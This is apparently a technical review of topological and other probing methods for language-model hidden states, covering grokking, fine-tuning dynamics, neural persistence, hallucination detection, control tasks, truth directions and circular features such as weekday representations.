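Other measurements also detected the transition, although they don't describe the shape that forms, as the loop does. In the transformer's embeddings, the total H0 lifetime, which is the length of the minimum spanning tree, had a correlation of −0.75 with accuracy, almost as strong as the longest loop's. The local intrinsic dimension, which is the estimated number of directions in which nearby points vary, rose to about 20–25 during memorisation and fell to about 5 at generalisation.

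Tang and colleagues acknowledge that persistent homology describes the geometry of the embeddings without explaining the mechanism. Fourier analysis, which splits the embeddings into repeating waves, helps identify which parts of the representation the network uses. A few frequencies came to dominate, and the network's accuracy with only those frequencies, or with them removed, closely tracked the onset of grokking.

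### Language models during fine-tuning

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, by Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), applies similar methods to four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Three were base models, trained only to predict text. The fourth, Phi-3-mini, was already instruction-tuned, meaning it had been trained to follow requests. The researchers fine-tuned each model on example answers chosen to be helpful, harmless or a mixture of both. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

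They recorded the final-token states of 250 prompts of each type at each checkpoint (a saved version of the model). They also saved a checkpoint every five steps up to step 50 to see the start of training in more detail. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the H1 barcodes of consecutive checkpoints and called it topological velocity. Most of the results concern potentially harmful prompts at the fourth of five layers.

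Topological velocity rose, peaked and fell within these first 50 steps. To test whether change was concentrated early, Malhotra and colleagues calculated the share of total movement in the first third of training. For example, if the velocities over nine intervals were 2, 6, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the share would be 12/18, or 67%, compared with 33% for steady movement. They then shuffled the order of the checkpoints many times and repeated the calculation each time.

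| Model | Starting point | Runs with significant early change | Step of topology peak | Step of output peak | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Base | 3 of 3 | – | – | about 2–3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Base | 2 of 3 | 15–20 | 20 | about 2–3% |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | Instruction-tuned | 3 of 3 | 5–10 | 5–15 | 8–40% |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 3 of 3 | 5–10 | 10 | about 2–3% |

Early change exceeded the shuffled-order comparison in 11 of the 12 runs. When the researchers retrained three of the models with different random seeds, the curves were nearly identical. The burst is reproducible, but it may not be surprising, because fine-tuning often changes a model fastest near the start. Shuffling the checkpoints only shows that the change wasn't spread evenly over time. The larger models appear to peak earlier, although a peak at step 5 falls in the first interval the experiment could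 measure.

### Was the model's behaviour changing too?

The base models still refused only about 2–3% of harmful prompts as their topology changed. Phi-3-mini's refusal rate reached 8–40%, depending on the type of training. Malhotra and colleagues argue that a model's representations can therefore change substantially without a corresponding change in coarse measures of behaviour.

The refusal rate is a coarse measure here. It is based on 60 prompts, so 2–3% is one or two refusals. A model could also change its tone, vocabulary or the details of its answers without refusing more often.

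They therefore also used a finer measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities of consecutive checkpoints, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. By this measure, the models' outputs were changing during the burst. The change in topology peaked one checkpoint before the change in output in five of nine runs, and at the same checkpoint in the other four. Checkpoints were five steps apart, so a one-checkpoint lead was the smallest the experiment could detect. The results give little evidence of a long hidden phase in which representations change before behaviour does.

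### Comparison with simpler measures of change

The researchers also tracked the movement of the same point clouds' centre, their total variance and the mean distance between their points. All three of these simpler measures detected the early burst. In Gemma, the movement of the centre and the change in variance had returned to baseline by about step 35, while topological velocity remained elevated. Malhotra and colleagues take this as evidence that persistent homology detects continuing reorganisation that the simpler measures miss.

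The continuing signal could also include noise from the method. The centre and the variance are averages, so small random movements of individual points tend to cancel out, but these movements accumulate in a Wasserstein distance. If 200 bars each move by 0.1, the order-2 distance used in the study is 0.1 × √200, or about 1.4. A useful control would add small random shifts to one checkpoint's hidden states and measure the resulting distance. If topological velocity late in training were well above that level, the case for continuing reorganisation would be stronger.

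Another control showed that a single feature can mislead. Random points from a Gaussian distribution, which have no meaningful shape, produced about 238 loops and an H0 persistence entropy of about 5.07. This is the maximum possible entropy for the study's samples of 160 points (log 159 ≈ 5.07), and the models' entropy after fine-tuning was close to it. The H0 bars of the fine-tuned models must therefore be nearly equal in length, as they are for random points in a high-dimensional space. The researchers conclude that the useful signal is how the whole set of features changes over time.

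Geometric measures that don't use topology can also divide training into phases. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* identifies "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking" phases in pretraining. It finds that supervised fine-tuning often has an entropy-seeking effect, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers has a compressing one. In Malhotra and colleagues' study, supervised fine-tuning lowered H0 entropy in the three base models and raised it in Phi-3-mini. The two papers measure different quantities, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Phi-3-mini was the only instruction-tuned model in the study, so it is unclear whether its earlier instruction tuning or some other property explains the increase.

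### Can topology identify what a model was trained to do?

Malhotra and colleagues report that helpful, harmless and mixed training have distinguishable effects on topological features. All three moved the features in similar directions, with median cosines of 0.79–0.94 between them, where 1 means the same direction. They differed mainly in how far the features moved, and harmless training usually had the largest effect.

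These signatures were absent during the early burst. The researchers trained each of three models three times per objective, giving nine runs per model, and compared the separation between objectives with the separation after regrouping the runs at random. The p-values were 0.998, 0.92 and 0.93, so the objectives were no further apart than random groups. Values this close to 1 could arise if runs with the same random seed resembled each other more than runs with the same objective.

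The differences at the end of training have not had the same test. A permutation test is impossible because the main experiment has only one run per objective, and relabelling three single runs leaves the distances between them unchanged. Some features in Gemma differed by one to two standard deviations, but repeated runs would be needed to show that the training objective caused this. The researchers do not treat their 64 overlapping samples of prompts as independent evidence, a common mistake that they show would make the differences look far more significant.

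The signal also depended on which tokens were used. Pooling the last 16 tokens of each prompt, instead of using only the final one, reduced the number of significant comparisons from 12 of 30 to none in Phi-3-mini, and from 10 of 30 to one in Mistral. These counts come from the test with overlapping samples, so they are only a rough guide to where the signal lies.

*Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cautious way to interpret changes between checkpoints. In its mathematical framework, a change in homology is only a "candidate" for a new capability. The change must also survive robustness tests, comparison with a null model and an independent test of behaviour.

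The grokking result nearly meets this standard for modular addition, since the loop recurs across seeds and primes, accompanies a rise in test accuracy, and weakens when permuted labels prevent generalisation. The fine-tuning burst is reproducible and coincides with a change in output, but the experiments don't identify anything the models had learned to do by then. A developer could use the burst to choose which checkpoints to examine and then test the model's answers there directly, since the barcode of 160 prompts can't show which answers changed or whether any improved.

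## Do topological features tell us more than simpler measurements?

A topological probe may succeed because of a simple difference between two classes of activations. One class might have more points, points that are further apart, or hidden states with larger norms. Any of these can change a barcode even if the underlying shape is the same. The classes may also lie in different parts of the space, so that a linear probe can separate them without topological features.

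Some of these explanations are hard to tell apart because typical distance and variance are almost the same measurement. The mean squared distance between two random points is exactly twice the total variance (the sum of the variances of all coordinates). Both also depend on the length of the hidden states, since doubling every hidden state's length doubles the distances and quadruples the variance.

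### What an H0 barcode measures

Many of the results in earlier sections depend mainly or entirely on H0. TIPS does as well on AmbigQA without loops, TOHA and Topological Uncertainty never compute them, and the mean H0 death was the most influential feature in Fay and colleagues' attack classifier. Computing H0 alone amounts to single-linkage clustering, a standard method that repeatedly merges the two closest groups of points (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023, *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*).

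If all the distances between points differ, more than half of the finite bars in an H0 barcode are just nearest-neighbour distances. The link between a point and its nearest neighbour always belongs to the minimum spanning tree, because it is the shortest way to connect that point to any other. Each link joins only two points, so at least n/2 of the n − 1 finite bars come from nearest-neighbour links. For a 20-token question, that is at least 10 of the 19 bars.

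H0 could add information through the remaining bars, which measure gaps between groups of points. A probe based on the mean H0 lifetime should at least beat one based on the mean nearest-neighbour distance.

### Neural persistence and the variance of weights

Neural persistence is the clearest case of a topological score that mostly tracks a simpler statistic. Rieck and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as a measure of a network's complexity, computed from the weights alone. They suggested using its growth to decide when to stop training, which would help when no labelled examples can be spared for validation.

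To compute the score, one takes the absolute value of every weight and divides it by the largest in the network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. Each layer of weights then becomes a graph, with the neurons on either side as vertices. If the maximum spanning tree of that graph has edge weights w, the layer's neural persistence is

NP = √(1 + Σ (1 − w)²).

Dividing by √(n + m − 1), where n and m are the numbers of neurons on the two sides, keeps the result between 0 and 1. The network's score is the average over its layers.

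Suppose a layer connects two neurons to three others through the weights 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. If the four large weights lead to only two of the three neurons, the tree has to use a weight of 0.1 to reach the third. It then contains 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the normalised score is 0.68. If the large weights reach all three, the tree contains 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the score is 0.53. The six weights and their variance are the same in both cases, so the score can depend on where the large weights are.

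Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, asked how much this matters in trained networks. Every neuron's strongest connection belongs to the maximum spanning tree, so the largest weight in each row and column of the weight matrix mostly determines the neural persistence score. The researchers used these maxima to derive upper and lower bounds on the score. The maxima depend on how much the weights vary and on whether the large ones are concentrated on a few neurons. In practice, layers with low variance also have a low average weight, so their maxima are smaller and their scores are higher.

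Girrbach and colleagues shuffled the weights within each matrix to separate the two influences, since shuffling keeps the variance but destroys any concentration. They tested this on linear classifiers, which have a single layer of weights, and on networks with two to four layers, each trained on one of three image datasets.

In the linear classifiers, shuffling the weights changed the score a lot, so their positions did matter. But the positions were similar in all the classifiers trained on the same dataset, and among those, the logarithm of the variance explained about 99% of the differences in score.

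In the deeper networks, shuffling any layer after the first usually changed the score by less than 0.02, about as much as retraining from a different starting point. Statistical tests found an effect of shuffling in 60 of the 72 first layers and in none of the 144 later ones. Each test compared only 20 networks with their shuffled versions, so it could have missed a small effect, but a score that shuffling changes only slightly would still be a poor measure of structure.

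The variance also worked about as well as neural persistence for deciding when to stop training. With the variance, training lasted two epochs (passes through the data) longer on average, and test accuracy was slightly higher. Since the variance takes much less computation, there is little reason to use neural persistence for this purpose in deep networks.

Girrbach and colleagues also found that the normalised score fell as the matrix grew, even when the weights were drawn from a fixed distribution. Dividing a topological score by its theoretical maximum therefore doesn't make networks of different sizes comparable, and the same may be true of point clouds of different sizes.

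### Deep graph persistence

The researchers' remedy, deep graph persistence, standardises the weights in each layer by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which reduces the influence of variance. It also replaces the separate layers with a single graph that connects the network's inputs directly to its outputs.

A path through the network is as strong as its weakest connection, and each input–output pair gets the strength of its strongest path. For example, if one path between a pair has connections of 0.9 and 0.2 and another has 0.5 and 0.4, their strengths are 0.2 and 0.4, so the pair gets 0.4. The score then comes from the maximum spanning tree of these pairs.

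Deep graph persistence no longer followed the variance, but it was no better as a stopping rule. It was more useful for detecting corrupted images. For that task, Girrbach and colleagues multiplied each weight by the incoming activation, as Topological Uncertainty does. The table shows how often, in percent, each method detected a corruption from 100 MNIST images.

| Method | Blur | Gaussian noise | Blacked-out pixels | Uniform noise |
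|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | 7.2 | 65.0 | 66.8 | 47.8 |
| Topological Uncertainty | 12.4 | 37.2 | 62.3 | 21.3 |
| Topological Uncertainty, standardised | 18.5 | 75.1 | 58.3 | 57.8 |
| Deep graph persistence, not standardised | 11.3 | 67.7 | 56.0 | 49.7 |
| Deep graph persistence | 20.2 | 79.2 | 58.1 | 64.7 |

Standardisation alone doubled Topological Uncertainty's detection rate for Gaussian noise and brought it close to the full method. For noise and blur, the overall size of the connections therefore obscured useful information rather than supplying it. This is some evidence in favour of Topological Uncertainty, whose score depends heavily on activation size.

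The useful information may still not be topological. A sorted list of tree strengths also reflects how much the connections vary in strength, regardless of where they are in the graph. Girrbach and colleagues could test this by shuffling the connections in each activation graph, as they did with the weights. They report that deep graph persistence was worse than the baselines at detecting subtler changes such as rotation and zoom.

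### Why distances become similar in high dimensions

Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and noise in that many coordinates can overwhelm the distances that a barcode depends on. Suppose two points are a distance δ apart, and each of their d coordinates receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Damrich and colleagues show that the expected squared distance becomes

δ² + 2σ²d.

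Each added dimension increases the contribution from noise but not the contribution from the true distance. The table applies the formula to a circle of radius 1 with σ = 0.25. It gives the typical distance between two points that were very close together before the noise was added, and between two points on opposite sides of the circle.

| Dimensions | Neighbouring points | Opposite points | Ratio |
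|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.06 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.28 |
| 4,096 | 22.63 | 22.72 | 1.004 |

In 4,096 dimensions, opposite sides of the circle are only 0.4% further apart than neighbours. The loop can't form until neighbouring points join, and by then the distance threshold is nearly large enough to join everything else and fill the loop in. When Damrich and colleagues tested 1,000 points with this much noise, ordinary persistent homology failed to find the loop above about 30 dimensions.

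*Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues, 2024) proves more general results for a fixed number of points as the number of dimensions grows. The error in the H0 barcode grows with the square root of the dimension. Loops are born and die at ever larger scales, while their lifetimes stay bounded. The stability theorem still holds, but the noise changes the distances so much that the theorem's bound on the error is too large to be useful.

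Hiraoka and colleagues study normalised principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions with the most variance and rescales them to the same spread. This correction stops the error from growing without limit, but it doesn't necessarily recover the original shape. They prove that the corrected barcode approaches the barcode of pure noise after the same correction. Damrich and colleagues found no consistent benefit from the rescaling, and noted that the method requires knowing the true number of dimensions in advance.

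Their own correction replaces straight-line distances with distances based on random walks. They connect each point to its nearest neighbours, and a walk moves along these connections at random. One such distance, effective resistance, depends on the average number of steps a walk takes to get from one point to another and back. A stray connection across the circle barely affects it, because most walks still go round the circle.

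These distances found the correct loops in more than ten times as many dimensions before they also failed. They also did better than straight-line distance on six single-cell gene-activity datasets where biology predicts one or more loops. The researchers used the best settings for each dataset, which requires knowing the true shape, but they report that the results were not very sensitive to the settings.

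The calculation probably exaggerates the problem for hidden states, because their variation is not spread equally over all coordinates. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) measured this in one model, using the largest value of each hidden-state coordinate over an answer's tokens. For correct answers, 64 of the 3,584 directions accounted for about 65% of the variance. But 64 is still more than the 30 at which the noisy circle disappeared.

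### Accurate probes without a recovered shape

A topological probe can still work when noise has erased the shape of the data. For example, two classes of points might be pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, with σ = 0.25 in one and σ = 0.26 in the other. The typical distance between points is 22.6 in the first class and 23.5 in the second, and distances within each class vary by only about 0.25. Both the H0 bars and the variance would distinguish the two classes almost perfectly.

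Sharma and colleagues found a subtler difference of this kind between correct and hallucinated answers. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in use. It is the exponential of an entropy that has the same formula as persistence entropy but uses each direction's share of the variance instead of each bar's share of the total lifetime. Effective rank was 2.0 to 2.2 times as high for hallucinated answers as for correct ones, and still 1.5 to 1.6 times as high when they compared one correct and one hallucinated answer to each question.

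When variance is spread over more directions, the distances between points become more similar. H0 bars should then be more equal in length, which raises persistence entropy. A topological study of these answers might therefore report a difference in shape that the variances along each direction already explain.

### Detecting errors without topology

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) argues that simple probes suffice because the hidden states of hallucinated answers have a different average from those of correct ones. Barcodes can't detect this difference, because shifting every point equally doesn't change the distances between them. So a mean shift can't explain a difference between two barcodes, but it may make barcodes unnecessary for detecting hallucinations.

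Even a single direction in a model's hidden states can help indicate whether an answer is correct. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) uses 50 examples to find such a direction. For a small Qwen model on science questions, it scored 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model gave its answer. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses another simple measure, the distance from a hidden state to the boundary where the model would choose a different output. Hallucinated responses lay closer to these boundaries than correct ones.

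Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, improve on an ordinary linear probe by adding a few artificial tokens to the text. Training adjusts the vectors for these tokens together with the probe's weights, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The table gives the AUROC of the linear probe, then of PEP, on trivia (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical questions (MedQA).

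| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.766 / 0.793 | 0.821 / 0.879 | 0.514 / 0.519 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.762 / 0.856 | 0.776 / 0.839 | 0.700 / 0.734 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.755 / 0.868 | 0.704 / 0.783 | 0.737 / 0.838 |

PEP was reliably better in eight of the nine cases. It can also predict errors before the model writes its answer, and in eight of nine cases this early version beat the linear probe that had access to the answer. But PEP is a less passive measurement than a linear probe. The added tokens change the hidden states, so a high score shows what one can get the model to compute, which may differ from what it computes on an ordinary question. PEP also takes much longer to train, up to 27 hours for the largest model.

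In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026) instead follow each token through the layers. They measure the cosine similarity between the token's hidden state at each layer and its state at the last layer, then find the layer τ where the similarity curve bends most sharply. One score measures how stable the similarity is before τ, and another measures its average slope after τ. They average the two scores and weight the tokens by attention.

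The average slope from layer τ to the last layer L depends only on τ, L and the similarity s at τ. The curve always ends at 1, because the last layer's state is compared with itself, so the slope is (1 − s)/(L − τ). With 32 layers, τ = 20 and s = 0.4, the slope is 0.05 regardless of the similarities at the layers in between.

The method achieved AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84 across six models and four question-answering datasets, and beat all the baselines. It needs only one answer per question, which reduced the running time for a 7-billion-parameter model from about 25 hours to one hour. But its two scores were often uninformative on their own. For that model on CoQA, they had AUROCs of 0.511 and 0.474 separately and 0.767 together. Two uninformative scores can become informative when combined if their irrelevant variation cancels out, but this would be unusual for an equally weighted average,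 so the result needs replication.

Intrinsic dimension, which Tang and colleagues tracked during grokking, also describes the arrangement of points without using homology. One way to estimate it is to measure how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. If doubling the radius raises the count from 5 to 40, an eightfold (2³) increase, the local dimension is 3. Unlike the mean H0 lifetime, this estimate does not change when the whole cloud is scaled uniformly. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, 2026) uses the first substantial peak in intrinsic dimension to choose which layer to probe, and reports that this layer is the best or close to it.

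Neither Mrykhin and Malykh nor Bu and colleagues tested a topological method, so their scores can't show whether topology would do better on the same answers. The eigenvalues of attention matrices have been compared directly with topological methods. They beat HalluZig's average result on NQ-Open and came close to CodeTD on generated programs. The two approaches overlap, since the number of connected components in a graph equals the number of zero eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix built from its connections. The eigenvalues also reflect how well connected each component is, which may be why they perform so well.

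The most demanding test is whether a probe improves on all the signals already available from the model's output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the output signals into one strong baseline and then added hidden states. This raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. A topological probe could have a high AUROC on its own and still add just as little to such a baseline.

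### How to isolate the effect of topology

How researchers split their data can matter more than which features they choose. Sharma and colleagues generated ten answers to each question and compared two ways of making a test set. Assigning individual answers at random, with 75% for training, puts about 94% of the questions in both sets. One existing detector's AUROC was up to 13.3 points higher with this split than with one that kept all the answers to a question together. A study that draws overlapping samples of prompts, as Fay and colleagues' does, would similarly need to split the prompts before building any point clouds. If the examples come from several datasets, each class should contain the same mixture, and the test set should include a source that is absent from training.

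Shuffling the labels and retraining can reveal a leak, but only if the shuffle keeps each question's labels together. Suppose a probe can identify questions from its training data and has learned which ones the model usually gets wrong. Shuffling the labels individually would remove the differences between questions, so the AUROC would be 0.5 and the leak would be missed. If whole sets of ten labels were swapped between questions instead, some questions would still have mostly wrong answers, and the AUROC would stay above 0.5.

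Comparing answers to the same question also helps show what a detector measures. On TruthfulQA, the detector HARP scored 77.5 when Sharma and colleagues pooled all the answers but only 67.8 when they compared answers within each question, so part of its success came from detecting hard questions.

Researchers can next control for the simplest properties of the cloud by drawing the same number of tokens from every prompt, which removes the effect of prompt length on TIPS's features, and rescaling the hidden states to equal norm. They should also train a baseline on the token count, mean activation norm, mean nearest-neighbour distance and total variance. Another baseline could use the input embeddings, which depend only on which tokens appear. On TruthfulQA, Sharma and colleagues' features scored 82.3 at the input embeddings and 87.5 at the best layer, so most of the signal was available before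 the model had processed the text.

A more specific test replaces each real cloud with the same number of random points, drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose variance in each direction matches the real cloud's (that is, one with the same covariance). The four corners of a square, for example, would become four random points from a distribution with equal spread horizontally and vertically, and these usually form no loop. If a probe trained and tested on the random clouds does as well as the original probe, covariance is enough to explain the original probe's performance. If the original does better, something else about the arrangement of the points matters. The same control could be applied to the late changes in topology that Malhotra and colleagues found during fine-tuning.

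Competing methods should also have the same number of features. Sharma and colleagues reduced each answer to 896 numbers in several ways. A random projection, which ignores the labels and the structure of the data, came within 2.4 to 5.2 points of their own method. A summary of 41 barcode statistics should therefore have to beat 41 principal components and 41 random projections, with the same classifier and the same amount of tuning.

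The last test is how well probes work on new datasets and models, where non-topological probes often fail. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes on two of their three datasets and tested them on the third, the linear probe scored 0.51 to 0.57 and PEP scored 0.52 to 0.63. One reason may be that models make different kinds of errors. *CrossHallu* (2026) reports that some models had low confidence when they hallucinated, while others more often made confident errors.

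Topological features might transfer between models better than linear probes do, because barcodes don't depend on a model's particular coordinates. Sharma and colleagues' detector fell from 82.5 to 48.8 on TyDiQA when they trained it on Qwen and applied it directly to Llama, and recovered to 77.3 after they fitted a mapping between the two models' features. A barcode classifier that worked on an unrelated model without such a mapping would do something a linear probe can't.

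## What can a topological probe reveal about what a model represents?

If a topological probe identifies ambiguous questions much better than chance, one could conclude that a classifier can predict ambiguity from the model's activations, that the model encodes ambiguity, or that the model uses this information when it answers. A good score on new questions is enough to show that a classifier can predict ambiguity. The model encodes ambiguity only if its activations contain information about ambiguity itself, and not just about something that often accompanies it, such as question length. To show that the model uses this information, researchers have to change it and find that the model's answers change in the expected way.

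### Control tasks

A flexible classifier can learn a task almost by itself, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the hidden states encode what it predicts. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, first trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels and trained the probes again. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

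A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network could learn random labels nearly as well as real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo represents.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the answer to this problem. But random labels may not isolate the classifier's contribution. Each random label depends on the word's identity, which hidden states encode, so the representation helps the probe predict these labels too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe whose accuracy on random labels was only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the paper, but other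 experiments there pointed to the opposite conclusion.

Many topological probes would easily pass the standard control. TIPS, the method for detecting ill-posed questions, fits a logistic regression to seven numbers, a model far too small to memorise random labels for thousands of questions. Passing the control would rule out memorisation, but the probe's results could still reflect prompt length.

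*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that suits this problem better. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the control shuffles the labels among states from the same position and retrains the probe, which can then learn only from position. The real probes outperform this control in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC gain of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent for TIPS would be to shuffle the labels among questions with the same number of tokens.

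### Do probes for truth and confidence generalise?

If a model encodes truth, a probe for truth should work on more than one kind of statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B onward, these probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10 they had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", so they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would behave the same way. Probes trained on the plain statements also worked on the negated ones in the middle layers.

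Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes to detect correct answers on seven question sets. Probes trained on general trivia worked on other trivia, but probes mostly transferred poorly to or from biology and mathematics. Pairs of probes with more similar directions transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59.

Confidence probes have a similar problem. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained over 2,000 of them for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026). They scored the probes on a scale where 0 means a random ordering and 1 an ideal one. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the more robust probes scored 0.63 on questions like those in its training data and 0.26 to 0.46 on less familiar ones. The probability the model assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 without any training. On long answers, that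 probability was useless, and no probe scored above 0.12 outside its training distribution in the main tests.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, blame clues in the answers, such as their length. They append the word "True" or "False" to each answer and train a probe to detect whether that word is right. Correct and incorrect answers are equally common in both classes, so the answer alone doesn't predict the label. Non-linear probes trained this way on one trivia set scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second question set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third. They beat ordinary correctness probes in five of six tests.

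The design removes fewer clues than the researchers suggest. If 80% of short answers were correct and 80% of long ones were wrong, a probe could predict "right" whenever a short answer precedes "True" or a long one precedes "False". It would succeed 80% of the time without any information about the facts. A linear probe given length and the appended word as separate inputs could not use this combination. The shortcut might therefore explain part of the non-linear probes' success and part of their advantage over linear ones.

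Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model may have a general representation of truth even if probes transfer poorly between domains, because a probe trained in one domain may have learned a mixture of general and specialised directions. Their linear probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one.

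Even that probe may combine separate directions for different domains rather than capture one general direction. If the directions for two domains are perpendicular, adding the two probes' weights can give a single probe that works in both. Azizian and colleagues found that summing their separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data.

Ying and colleagues then removed information from the hidden states by training a probe, projecting its direction out of every state, and training another probe on what remained. After removing four directions that predicted truth in all domains, they could still find directions that predicted it in one domain and scored close to chance in the others. Steering the model along these specialised directions raised its confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction slightly worsened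 performance. A direction can therefore predict truth in every domain without helping the model choose true answers. Many studies of truth directions do not include steering tests, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that it does not examine whether models use the directions it finds.

### What rotating and stretching do to a barcode

A linear probe gives researchers a direction they can erase or steer along, but a barcode does not, because it depends only on the distances between points.

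An example with four prompts at the corners of the unit square shows what this leaves out. A and B are true statements, at the bottom left and top left, and C and D are false statements, at the top right and bottom right. The table shows the effect of three changes.

| Change | H0 deaths | Loop's lifetime ÷ diameter | Can a retrained linear probe separate true from false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 0.293 | Yes |
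| Rotate the square by 90° | 1, 1, 1 | 0.293 | Yes, along the other axis |
| Swap B and C | 1, 1, 1 | 0.293 | No |
| Stretch the square to 3 by 1 | 1, 1, 3 | 0.051 | Yes |

Rotating the points changes which axis separates true from false but leaves the barcode the same, so the barcode doesn't show which direction encodes which content. Swapping B and C puts the true statements at opposite corners, where no straight line can separate them from the false ones. The barcode still doesn't change, because the points occupy the same four positions.

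Stretching has the opposite effect. The diagonals now measure √10, or 3.162, so the loop forms at 3 and fills in at 3.162. Its lifetime is only 0.162, or 0.051 of the diameter. Dividing a linear probe's horizontal weight by 3 keeps its output exactly the same for every prompt.

The network's next layer could make the same correction. In a plain network, one can triple a coordinate of the hidden state and divide the next layer's weights on that coordinate by 3 without changing any output. Two networks can therefore behave identically on every input and have different barcodes. (Transformers normalise their hidden states between layers, which makes this trade less simple.)

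For a single short prompt, stretching can change the barcode into almost any other. Twenty token states normally span 19 dimensions, so some combination of shifting, rotating and stretching can turn them into any other 20 points that span 19 dimensions, including 20 equidistant points. But a topological probe compares many prompts, and the same transformation would have to apply to all of them, so the differences between prompts are less arbitrary than any one barcode.

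Ying and colleagues' results suggest that scale matters in practice. Ordinary cosine similarity between probe directions explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a version weighted by the covariance of the data explained 98%. Unlike the ordinary version, the weighted one does not change when the data are stretched and the probes adjusted to match.

Clouds with different shapes can also have the same barcode. Three points in a row, one unit apart, have H0 deaths at 1 and 1 and no loop, and so do the three corners of a triangle with sides of 1, 1 and 1.5.

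### The weekday circle

We can't tell what a loop represents until we know which inputs lie on it. Seven points evenly spaced around a circle have a barcode with one long H1 bar. Ignoring rotations and reflections, there are 360 ways to assign the days of the week to those points. All 360, including calendar order and alphabetical order, have the same barcode.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found points arranged in circles, in calendar order, in the hidden states of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into simpler components, and grouped components that point in similar directions. When they coloured the points in one group by the word that produced them, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle.

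They then tested whether models use such circles. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Which day is two days from Monday?" For each question, they moved the day's hidden state to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything else in that state with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a question about the other day.

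GPT-2 also encodes the calendar circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, where random guessing would give about 7 and 12. These results show no sign that it uses the circles for this task.

Even when a model answers correctly, the circle may matter less than it seems to. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating halfway round the circle of months. They copied the relevant part of the hidden state from month questions into ordinary addition problems. The model never answered these with a month, and in over 60% of cases it gave the sum from the month question, such as 14, or that sum plus 100.

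Llama does the addition around layer 18, at the last token of the question. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle of months at that token until layers 22 to 25. This resembles the two loops that Gardinazzi and colleagues followed in Mistral, an earlier one at the month names and a later one just before the answer. If Mistral does the arithmetic in the same way, the two loops show how it represents the question and the answer, but not how it computes the answer. The circular patterns that Llama uses for the addition repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, not every 12.

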